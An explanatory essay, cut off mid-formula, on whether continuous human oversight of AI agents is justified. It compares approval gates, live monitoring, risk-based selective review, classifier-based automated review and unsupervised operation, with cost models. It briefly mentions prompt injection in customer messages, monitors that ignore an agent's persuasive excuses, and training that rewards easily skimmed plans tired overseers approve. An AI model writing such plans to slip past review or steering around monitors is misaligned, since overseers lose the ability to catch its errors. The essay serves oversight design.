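# Is continuous human oversight of AI systems justified?

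## What continuous oversight means and what it is compared with

Continuous human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, can follow what the system does at every stage of its operation and approve or stop it. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as files, email or payments. A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it, but an agent with access to a payment system can send money itself. Supporters of continuous oversight want a person to be able to stop such a payment. Critics reply that watching everything is slow and expensive, and that overseers often miss the errors they are there to catch, which gives everyone else false assurance.

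Researchers do not agree on what "oversight" covers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give particular people the job and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead uses "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or during operation, and "oversight" largely for policy and for finding and repairing failures. Its underlying point, that watching a system prevents failures only if the watcher can also act, holds under either definition.

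### Two senses of "stage"

"At every stage" can refer to the life of a system, as people design, test, release, use and review it. It can also refer to the steps of a single operation, from taking in information to acting on it. Confusing the two matters because a company whose engineers built the system, whose testers tried it and whose auditors read the logs each quarter can truthfully report that it has people at every stage, even if nobody was watching when the system paid the wrong customer.

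Even the life cycle is more complicated than that list suggests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that one cycle runs inside another. The provider, which develops the system, is responsible for it from its first deployment until its retirement. During that time the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, repeatedly sets it up, uses it and inspects it. So when the deployer looks back at last week's work, the provider is still in the middle of the operation stage.

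An influential paper that predates today's AI, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a single operation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system may therefore collect and analyse information by itself but leave the choice to a person.

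Continuous oversight concerns these steps, which take place while the system is in use. Earlier stages still matter because someone has to build controls, such as a stop button, before anyone can use them.

An invented case makes the steps concrete. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds, 1,000 of them a day. A member of staff who oversaw the agent at every step would have the following to do:

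- **Gathering information.** The agent opens the customer's message, the order record and the courier's tracking data. The overseer checks that it has the right customer and the right order, and that the message contains no planted text meant to steer the agent.
- **Analysing it.** The agent works out whether the claim fits the shop's refund policy. The overseer compares that reading with the documents. Did the tracking data really show a lost parcel, or only a late one?
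- **Choosing.** The agent settles on a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement or a refusal. The overseer considers whether the choice is reasonable, for instance when a kettle broke one day after the deadline for returns.
- **Acting.** The agent sends the payment and writes to the customer. The overseer checks the amount and the account, and can hold the payment back. Afterwards a mistake may be hard to undo.

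An error at one step in this list carries through to the later ones. If the agent opened the wrong order at the start, its analysis, choice and payment may all be correct for that order, even though the customer never complained about it. An overseer who saw only the final payment request would find nothing odd in it. An overseer who follows every step can catch the mistake earlier, but has to check each one, which takes much more work than approving payments.

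### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

Continuous oversight can take two forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. They argue that the two roles differ in kind, and that older scales of automation hide this. On the scale they discuss, at level five the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. The levels are adjacent, but the default changes from waiting to acting. In the refund case, if the overseer is away, customers wait for their refunds when the shop has a human in the loop, whereas with a human on the loop the refunds go out, including the mistaken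 ones.

The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies between documents. In 2019 guidelines, the European Union's expert group on AI described it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", according to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin. The group added that in many cases this is not possible or necessarily desirable. A capability to intervene is weaker than requiring human approval, because the system can carry on if nobody intervenes.

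A gate can also let a person change a proposed action, rather than only approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action, and in the other, a person can change the details or add context before the action runs. With the second mode, a refund clerk could cut a payment from $90 to $60 instead of rejecting it.

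Reviewing afterwards differs from approving or watching because it comes too late to change the case under review, though it can change how the system handles later ones. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this work for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The team used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality first. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even with a better interface.

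Real-time oversight differs from review afterwards in that the reviewer can still change the outcome. Baum and Laux make clear that the distinction does not depend on elapsed time. A clerk who checks a batch of refunds that the shop has held until five o'clock can still stop any of them. If the shop sends the money immediately and the clerk reads the log ten minutes later, the clerk can only ask for it back.

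Late review can reveal patterns that don't show in single decisions. Somebody who studies a month of refund decisions might notice that the agent refuses customers in one district twice as often as customers elsewhere, but a clerk who looks at one refund at a time will not. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight of its legal and contractual obligations. Continuous oversight belongs to the real-time layer and cannot replace the others.

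People can also influence a system in advance by limiting what it may do. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust the distance at which the brakes engage. In the shop, the equivalent is a cap on the size of any refund. Such limits may do a lot of good, but they are not continuous oversight, because nobody follows what the system does within them.

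### What an overseer needs

A person assigned to oversee a system may be unable to affect it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power, meaning some available action that would make a difference, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The overseer also needs the self-control to stay focused on the task and follow through on a decision, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

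Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into questions that an organisation can ask about a particular job. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available and whether the overseer can detect the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. For intervening, they ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment.

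An overseer's job can supply relevant knowledge without a view of the system, or the reverse. A clerk who knows the refund policy by heart may still be unable to judge a request that reads only "Approve $60 for order 4417?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with software agents, in approval prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving an ordinary-looking setup script authorises whatever code it contains, so even an expert who reads the prompt carefully has not seen the code that will run.

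Time affects both an overseer's knowledge and their power to intervene. An overseer with a few seconds per case cannot take in the facts, and Sterz and colleagues note that if the chance to override lasts only a split second, the overseer may be unable to press the button. They also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

An overseer can have the wrong intentions without any malice. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of refunds closed per hour has a reason not to look closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing overseers who have the expertise to evaluate the output and who don't benefit when it is approved.

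Attention is probably the hardest of these to secure, and two common terms describe its failure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues explain that this becomes more likely when a system is reliable, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other work. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many routine requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the overseer agreed with each one. A rest break might reduce approval fatigue but do little about automation bias, which can affect even the first decision of the day.

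Oversight is nominal, existing only on paper, when the overseer lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues regard this as worse than a simple gap in protection, since it gives people responsibility for harm they could not prevent. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. One useful measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. It applies equally to people and software, so the two can be compared.

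### The four options

**Continuous oversight** of the refund agent would mean either that a clerk approves each refund, or that staff watch a live feed and each payment goes out after a short delay unless someone stops it. Either way, a person can also open the messages, records and reasoning behind the payment. At one minute per refund, overseeing 1,000 refunds a day would take nearly seventeen hours of work.

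**Selective oversight** means that a person checks only some actions, chosen by risk, by sampling or at set points. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out a common design for choosing by risk. Rules first block the actions the agent must never take, then let low-risk actions through and send the rest to a person. They sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. The shop might forbid payments to any account other than the one the customer paid from, let refunds under $50 pass, and send the rest to a clerk, along with a random handful of the small ones. The design's weakness is that a dangerous action the rules class as harmless never reaches a person. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's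 rights is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is low.

**Automated review** means that software, often another AI model, checks each action in place of a person. In the shop, a second model would compare every proposed refund with the customer's request and the order record, and block those that did not match. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses automated review in its auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision. The design mixes several options, since low-risk actions such as reading files skip the classifier, and the agent has to turn to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in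 a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default on most of its subscription plans, though its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

**Unsupervised operation** means that nobody is assigned to review or stop the system while it runs. Claude Code also offers this, through a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". The cap on payments would still apply to an unsupervised refund agent. The shop would learn of other mistakes from customers' complaints or the monthly accounts, and by then the agent might have repeated an error several thousand times.

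## The argument for oversight at every stage, and the objections to it

The case for continuous oversight rests on four premises:

1. AI systems fail in ways that nobody can list beforehand.
2. A person who is watching can notice a failure and stop it.
3. Stopping a failure where it arises costs less than repairing the damage later.
4. Without an overseer, designers have to foresee every failure, and the people whom the system affects bear the cost of whatever the designers missed.

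If all of this is true, a system with an overseer at every stage is safer than one without, and the overseer eases the burden on designers and the public. In the refund shop, the engineers would not have to imagine every trick a dishonest customer might try, because a clerk would notice any unusual payment before it was sent.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend a similar conclusion. They sort agents into five levels by how much the AI model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools and their settings; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and only this level counts as fully autonomous. They collected claims about the benefits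 and harms of agents from research, marketing and news reports, and grouped them under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how handing over more control affects each value.

A more autonomous agent can help with more kinds of task, but it also poses greater risks to safety, security and privacy. The team found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Their survey relies on reasoning and doesn't measure how often agents at each level do damage, so it gives reason to think the risks grow with autonomy but doesn't show how large they are.

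The paper's definition also concerns what a system can do, regardless of who supervises it. A refund agent with three fixed tools could run all night with nobody watching and still count as semi-autonomous. So the paper supports keeping some human control, which is much less than continuous oversight.

### Do the premises hold?

The premise about unlisted failures has the most support. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Samir Passi point out that agents are useful because they work without step-by-step instructions. For the same reason, nobody can write down every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents cannot afford to do it thoroughly.

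*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes a similar problem in policing. A tool that only matches faces has a measurable error rate, because its developers settled in advance what counts as a correct match. No such standard exists for a summary of a witness statement, which can mislead by leaving out something important even if every sentence in it is true.

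Even so, a designer can limit the damage from a failure without having foreseen it. A $50 cap on refunds limits the loss whether the cause is fraud, a misread order or a software fault. An overseer has to recognise failures that nobody could describe to them in training. People can sometimes do this, because they know things about the situation that the system does not. But the fact that designers can't foresee every failure doesn't show that a person is the best protection against surprises.

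A person watching a system can sometimes notice a failure and stop it, as in a case Mitchell and colleagues describe. In 1980, computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. They could do this because they had independent evidence, which a clerk lacks if he sees only an AI agent's own summary of a refund.

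A year earlier, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made an accident worse. Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Automatic safety systems started extra pumps, but the operators' instruments misled them into thinking there was too much water. They switched the pumps off, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Anyone with the power to stop a system can also stop it when it is working correctly. The premise therefore needs a stronger claim, that overseers prevent more harm than they cause, which will be true of only some jobs.

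Whether stopping a failure is easier than repairing it depends on the failure. Mitchell and colleagues argue that one mistake by an agent can set off a cascade that takes time and effort to untangle, though they don't estimate how much. If an agent leaks someone's medical records, the leak can't be repaired, so stopping it beforehand is plainly better.

The premise compares stopping one failure with repairing one. For ordinary mistakes, this leaves out most of the cost, because an overseer also has to check all the actions that were fine. Suppose 5 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong, by $60 each. A clerk who catches all five saves $300, but checking every refund costs about $333 at one minute each and $20 an hour. The shop would do better to accept the losses, unless some mistakes are much larger or do harm that can't be measured in money.

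The premise about designers presents too stark a choice, because a company with no overseer can still build in automatic halts, hear customers' appeals and compensate people for its errors. An overseer also adds to the work of design as well as taking some away, since somebody has to anticipate how a person with a stop button will behave. Elish quotes the journalist Mike Gray's remark that the designers at Three Mile Island had thought of everything except what would happen if the operators intervened.

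Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that people should oversee the system at some stage. To justify oversight at every stage, the argument also needs the claim that nobody can tell beforehand which actions are safe to leave unwatched.

Relins and Birks make a good case for oversight at every stage in policing. Under many official frameworks, "high-stakes" uses should get closer scrutiny, but the stakes depend on how an output is later used. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor may rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Software that sorts incoming reports may also seem routine, but it may repeatedly give low priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one group. And if every officer uses AI for small jobs, the combined effect on what the force knows and decides may exceed that of any single prominent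 system.

This is a real difficulty for selective oversight, but much less of one where the consequences do not spread. For example, a $40 refund to the card the customer paid with is not passed around an organisation the way a summary is.

### People often cannot notice

An overseer of an AI agent has to follow its plan, choice of tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The overseer is often also the user, who is trying to get something else done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi defend human oversight, but they conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that present agents make human oversight worse over time.

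They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has, and so the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when a person is needed. Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. All 228 people on board died, less than five minutes after the sensors froze. The crash shows how badly people can perform when they have to take over in an emergency at the last minute, but it doesn't justify going back to manual flight, because, as Elish also notes,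 automation has made flying much safer overall.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a worry specific to AI. Developers often train models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed plans. Those plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable. They present this loop as a risk, and it could arise without any developer intending it.

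The best reply is that poor oversight is a reason to improve it. Overseers who do badly under present conditions might do well under better ones, and the three authors collect a long list of possible changes:

- The overseer writes down their own decision before seeing the agent's.
- The employer plants known errors in the agent's work, and gives an overseer who misses them a break or more training.
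- Staff move between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI so that they don't lose the skill.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as a whole, so that the overseer can judge related actions together.

Breaks and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgment is failing. But much of the list comes from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper calls for studies of how well such measures work with agents. Answering that question will require experiments that measure what share of errors overseers catch.

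Two of the more practical ways to improve continuous oversight involve doing less of it. One is to present work in batches, which means that nobody approves each step as it happens. The other is to let the agent act freely within set limits and save the overseer's attention for decisions that need human judgment, which is selective oversight.

### The burden moves to the overseer

According to the argument, oversight would relieve designers and the public of a burden. Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone* suggests that this burden may fall on the human overseer instead. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

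The operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, and the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." But the operators' control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish observes that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

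In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down, possibly at a streamed programme. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver bore some blame, but Elish asks whether a company should rely on a person to sit idle for hours and then react within seconds, when decades of research indicate that people are bad at this.

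The human operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public learned that a software error was responsible. Elish points to two differences from cases where the operator was blamed. The technician could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when the nearest person is the easiest to blame.

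Defenders of oversight can reply that moving a burden is sometimes an improvement. A trained, paid clerk who can hold a payment can deal with an error better than a customer who finds it on a bank statement. That seems right, provided the clerk has the time and authority to act. If the company gives the clerk four seconds per refund and records their name beside each approval, it shifts the blame for errors to the clerk without giving them the control to prevent those errors.

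The reply fails completely when the overseer is also the person affected. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi find that the duty to oversee agents now falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell users to double-check the results but rarely equip them to do so. If someone's agent deletes their files, they lose the files and take the blame for not preventing it.

### False assurance

An overseer can make a system more dangerous if everyone else becomes less careful. Suppose the shop runs its agent unsupervised, so it caps refunds at $50. It then hires a clerk to approve every payment and, reassured, raises the cap to $500. If the clerk is approving everything by the second week, the shop has replaced a working safeguard with one that does nothing. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a related criticism of governments that rely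 on human oversight to make their algorithms safe.

The Uber car partly fits this pattern. It was a Volvo whose automatic safety features were off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Elish reports that the car would probably have braked in time if these features had been on. Elish does not show that Uber switched them off because a driver was present, but the driver was the remaining protection.

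Whether nominal oversight is worse than none depends on how many errors the overseer catches and how much other people relax their own precautions. Suppose an unsupervised agent makes ten serious errors a month, and an overseer who stops a fifth of them reduces the number to eight. If the company then tests less and lets the agent do more, the agent might make fifteen errors. The same overseer would stop three, leaving twelve, and the public would be worse off than with no overseer.

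A company can avoid this by keeping its other safeguards in place until tests, for instance with planted errors, have shown that the overseer stops a known share of mistakes. In principle this fully answers the objection, which applies only to untested oversight. But an untested overseer is cheap, and a company that mainly wants to reassure its customers or a regulator has little reason to test how well the overseer performs.

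### Checking everything cancels the gain

Relins and Birks argue that the usual promise of a human in the loop, to combine the speed of automation with the safety of human judgment, is incoherent for many tasks now proposed for general-purpose AI.

With a narrow tool, the person and the software do different jobs. A face-matching system produces a score, and the officer adds what the system can't know, such as that the suspect was abroad that week. The officer doesn't need to repeat the matching. But a general-purpose model that writes an intelligence summary is doing the officer's own job. To find an error in the summary, the officer has to know the correct analysis already or work it out from the documents, so the summary was either unnecessary or saved no work. The force can therefore increase oversight of such a model only by giving up some of the automation.

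The argument that oversight cancels the saving from automation holds only if checking takes about as long as doing the work, and often it takes much less. A clerk can compare a refund with the order record in seconds, though handling the whole complaint might take ten minutes. Summaries are among the hardest things to check, because nothing in them shows what was left out. Quick checks also have limits even where they look most promising. Relins and Birks cite research by Rein on computer code, which was chosen because automatic tests could measure success, but code that passed was often still unfit for use. Careful review therefore reduces the saving from automation by an amount that varies with the task, and for some analytical work it may eliminate the saving.

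Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools wherever these can do the job, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods for evaluating them in specific policing tasks. They do not conclude that police should review less, but they think forces shouldn't yet use a system that human review cannot make safe.

### Authors who favour more autonomy

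Others draw the opposite conclusion from the burden of review. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, compares mandatory human review to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, accepts that AI can repeat one error at great scale. But he thinks testing before release, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system control that risk better than having a person review every decision. He would also have a different AI model review the work. He would keep human review before a decision takes effect for a small class of cases that seriously affect an individual.

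The comparison is memorable but imperfect, because the car still had a driver to steer and brake after the man with the flag, whose job was to warn others, went away. Palmer's proposal goes further and removes the driver as well for most decisions. It also depends on how well monitoring software and second models catch errors, for which the essay gives no figures. Palmer is more persuasive in pointing out that organisations don't check every action of their human staff either. They restrict access, check samples of the work and extend trust as people earn it.

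A few writers have defended full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues cite the robotics researchers Lambrinos and Scheier, who held that building complete agents helps explain human intelligence, and the film director Alex Garland, who suggested that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Neither point is a reason not to monitor an agent that handles payments.

Two further arguments for relaxing oversight rest on predictions. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, which are much harder to supervise. The second is that better training will produce agents that need no oversight. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail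 some of them however well it works.

### Accountability and the right to a human decision

Some reasons for involving people would still apply even if machines made fewer mistakes. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) propose a human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, duties or basic interests, including those on hiring, criminal sentences, loans and welfare benefits. The right would forbid AI from making some of these decisions, and for others it would let people opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards.

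Their main example is the courtroom. They acknowledge the attractions of AI judges, who might be faster, cheaper and more consistent, in a world where Brazil alone has a backlog of 100 million cases. They also doubt that AI would decide well, but admit that this doubt could fade as the technology improves. So they rest the right on three features of how a good judge decides:

- **Explanation.** A litigant wants the reasons that actually produced the decision. Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of patent cases about as well as top lawyers do, relies partly on the names of the judge and the parties, which justify nothing.
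- **Accountability.** A judge chooses to apply the law in a particular case and can answer for that choice. The officials who installed an AI judge are answerable too, but only in a distant way, since they never considered the case.
- **Solidarity.** A judge who shows mercy to someone with a terrible childhood can think that the same might have happened to them. A machine could pass the identical sentence, and it would not mean the same thing.

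In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that a general right to a human decision has a sound basis. Huq notes that people design and train every system, so no decision is free of human involvement. The right must therefore mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified someone. Huq examines four possible grounds for it: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to decide each case individually and on the basis of reasons, and the wider effects on society.

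On accuracy, Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. Under public pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and it found far fewer once people made the decisions instead. On the wider effects, Huq shares the fear that machine decisions will strengthen governments and large companies, but doubts that individuals could restore the balance by separately requesting human decisions. Huq finds the other two grounds no more convincing, and tentatively suggests a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* instead, from a system that avoids flawed training data and meets common standards of performance.

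Appeals to a human reviewer can even add errors. In the Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines an automated grading system in which the parents who contest their children's deserved low marks are mostly wealthy. If human reviewers give way to them, the marks become less accurate overall. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never handle, but also that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

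The two positions are closer than their titles make them sound. Ober and Tasioulas concede that their case is not conclusive and leave the exact scope of the right to democratic debate. Huq agrees that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, which would exclude them from much of the work of courts. They disagree most over high-volume decisions such as hiring and welfare claims, which Huq considers suitable for machines and Ober and Tasioulas would include under the right. For these decisions, the main question is whether being heard by a person is worth some loss of accuracy. Anyone who has tried to explain an unusual situation to an automated form will understand why it might be. It is harder to say how many extra errors someone should accept in exchange, and the answer surely differs between a job application and a prison sentence.

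Neither position gives much support to continuous oversight. An appeal can satisfy the right even if nobody watched the machine. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person found the error by investigating afterwards. Continuous oversight can also fail to satisfy the right, since a clerk who approves a thousand refunds a day oversees every one of them without giving any customer a hearing.

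## What formal models say about how much to check

Whether an overseer is worth having depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm each error does, how many errors the overseer catches and what resources the checking takes. Formal models relate these quantities and show how large each would have to be for continuous oversight to be worthwhile, but the actual values have to come from other evidence.

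### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent's action is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong action that nobody stops does harm *H*. A reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions (the catch rate), and each review costs *c*. The reviewer also stops a share *f* of the sound actions by mistake, and each mistaken stop does harm *B*, for instance by making an honest customer wait.

Without review, the expected loss per action is p·H. With review, it falls to p·(1 − d)·H, but the organisation now pays for the review and for the sound actions that the reviewer blocks. Review therefore pays when

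p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average harm that one review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Engineers have long reasoned this way about alarms and operators. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, weighted by how serious each mistake is and how often failures occur.

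Suppose 0.5% of the online shop's 1,000 daily refunds are wrong. The shop now sells jewellery, so each mistake costs $2,000. A clerk paid $20 an hour takes three minutes to review a refund, so each review costs $1, and the clerk never blocks a correct refund.

| Policy | Cost of review per day | Errors that get through | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Review everything, catch 60% | $1,000 | 2 | $5,000 |
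| Review everything, catch 20% | $1,000 | 4 | $9,000 |
| Review the riskiest tenth, which holds 80% of the errors, and catch 60% | $100 | 2.6 | $5,300 |

The break-even catch rate is c divided by p·H, here $1 divided by $10, or 10%. Even a clerk who catches only 20% of errors saves the shop $1,000 a day. This is a point in favour of mediocre oversight, as long as the shop doesn't relax its other safeguards because it has a clerk.

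The result holds only if errors are expensive. In the earlier example, where each wrong refund cost $60, a clerk cost more than they saved even if they caught every error.

The jewellery example shows that both full and selective review can be far better than none, but it doesn't settle which of the two is better. Reviewing everything wins by only $300 a day. The 900 less risky refunds contain one error between them, so checking them costs $900 and prevents $1,200 of harm on average. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the order:

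- **False stops.** If clerks wrongly block 1% of sound refunds and each block costs $50, full review costs about $5,500 a day and selective review about $5,350.
- **Attention.** Full review takes 50 hours of work a day, while the riskiest tenth takes five. If clerks with the lighter load catch 64% of errors instead of 60%, selective review comes out slightly ahead.
- **Sorting.** Selective review does well here because the shop can tell which refunds are risky. If it checked a random tenth instead, it would lose $9,500 a day, hardly better than with no oversight.

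If nobody can tell which of an AI system's actions are riskier, each extra review has the same average net benefit or loss, so the best policy is to check every action or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a similar rule for inspecting goods in factories. Papadakis tested it against several manufacturing cases and found that practice matched it. Deming hoped that better processes would let factories stop inspecting every item, but in several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

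Deming's rule also assumes that somebody monitors the process continuously and keeps out batches made while it is malfunctioning. For an AI agent, checking random samples of its work can provide part of that monitoring. The checks stop few errors directly, but the shop can use them to estimate the error rate and detect changes in it.

In practice, the shop wouldn't know at the start what its error rate was or which refunds contained most of the errors. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) treats this as a learning problem, with a fixed budget for human checks and many tasks of unknown reliability. Its algorithm uses the results of early checks to allocate later ones.

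Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that some systems give clearer signs of when they are likely to be wrong, which makes it easier to select their errors for review.

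An inequality about averages can also mislead when a single error could be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $1,000, but the probability is usually a guess, and a company that the loss would bankrupt has reason to pay more than $1,000 to avoid the risk. The result also depends on whose harm *H* includes. A company that counts only its own losses will check too little if its customers bear the rest.

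### Several checks on the same work

Under continuous oversight, a person can check the same work several times, as the agent gathers information, analyses it, chooses what to do and acts. Suppose there are three checks and each catches 60% of errors. If missing an error at one check doesn't change the chance of missing it at the next, 6.4% of errors (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three. If all three checks miss the same errors, 40% get through, the same as with a single check.

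In the jewellery shop, whether extra checks are worth buying depends on whether they miss the same errors. With one check on every refund, the total cost is $5,000 a day. A second independent check lowers it to $3,600, but a third raises it to $3,640 because too few errors remain to justify another $1,000 of work. If the checks all miss the same errors, the total cost with three is $7,000 a day, which is $2,000 more than with one.

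The multiplication also works only if every check has a chance to catch the error. Only the last check can catch an error made at the last step. For example, a clerk who approves the agent's choice of refund can't catch a wrong account number that the agent enters afterwards.

Real checks usually fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Nuclear safety analysts have a standard method for these intermediate cases, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). When one human action has failed, the analyst raises the estimated chance that the next one fails too. The increase is 5% of the gap between the ordinary chance of failure and certainty at low dependence, a seventh of the gap at moderate dependence, and half at high dependence. If three checks each miss 40% of errors on their own, these rules imply that about 7%, 9% and 20% of errors would get past all three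 at low, moderate and high dependence respectively.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the method's creators assumed these values without evidence and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the mistakes of student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. Across eight pairs of actions, failing the first moved the chance of failing the second about 20% to 100% of the way to certainty. Each estimate rests on only 12 to 16 trials, and every pair had failed together at least once, so the estimates are probably too high. The pairs were also successive steps in running a plant, which may differ from checks by separate reviewers. Still, the wide range is a reason not to assume any one value.

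For two checkers, the share of errors that both miss follows exactly from three numbers, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out:

share missed by both = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

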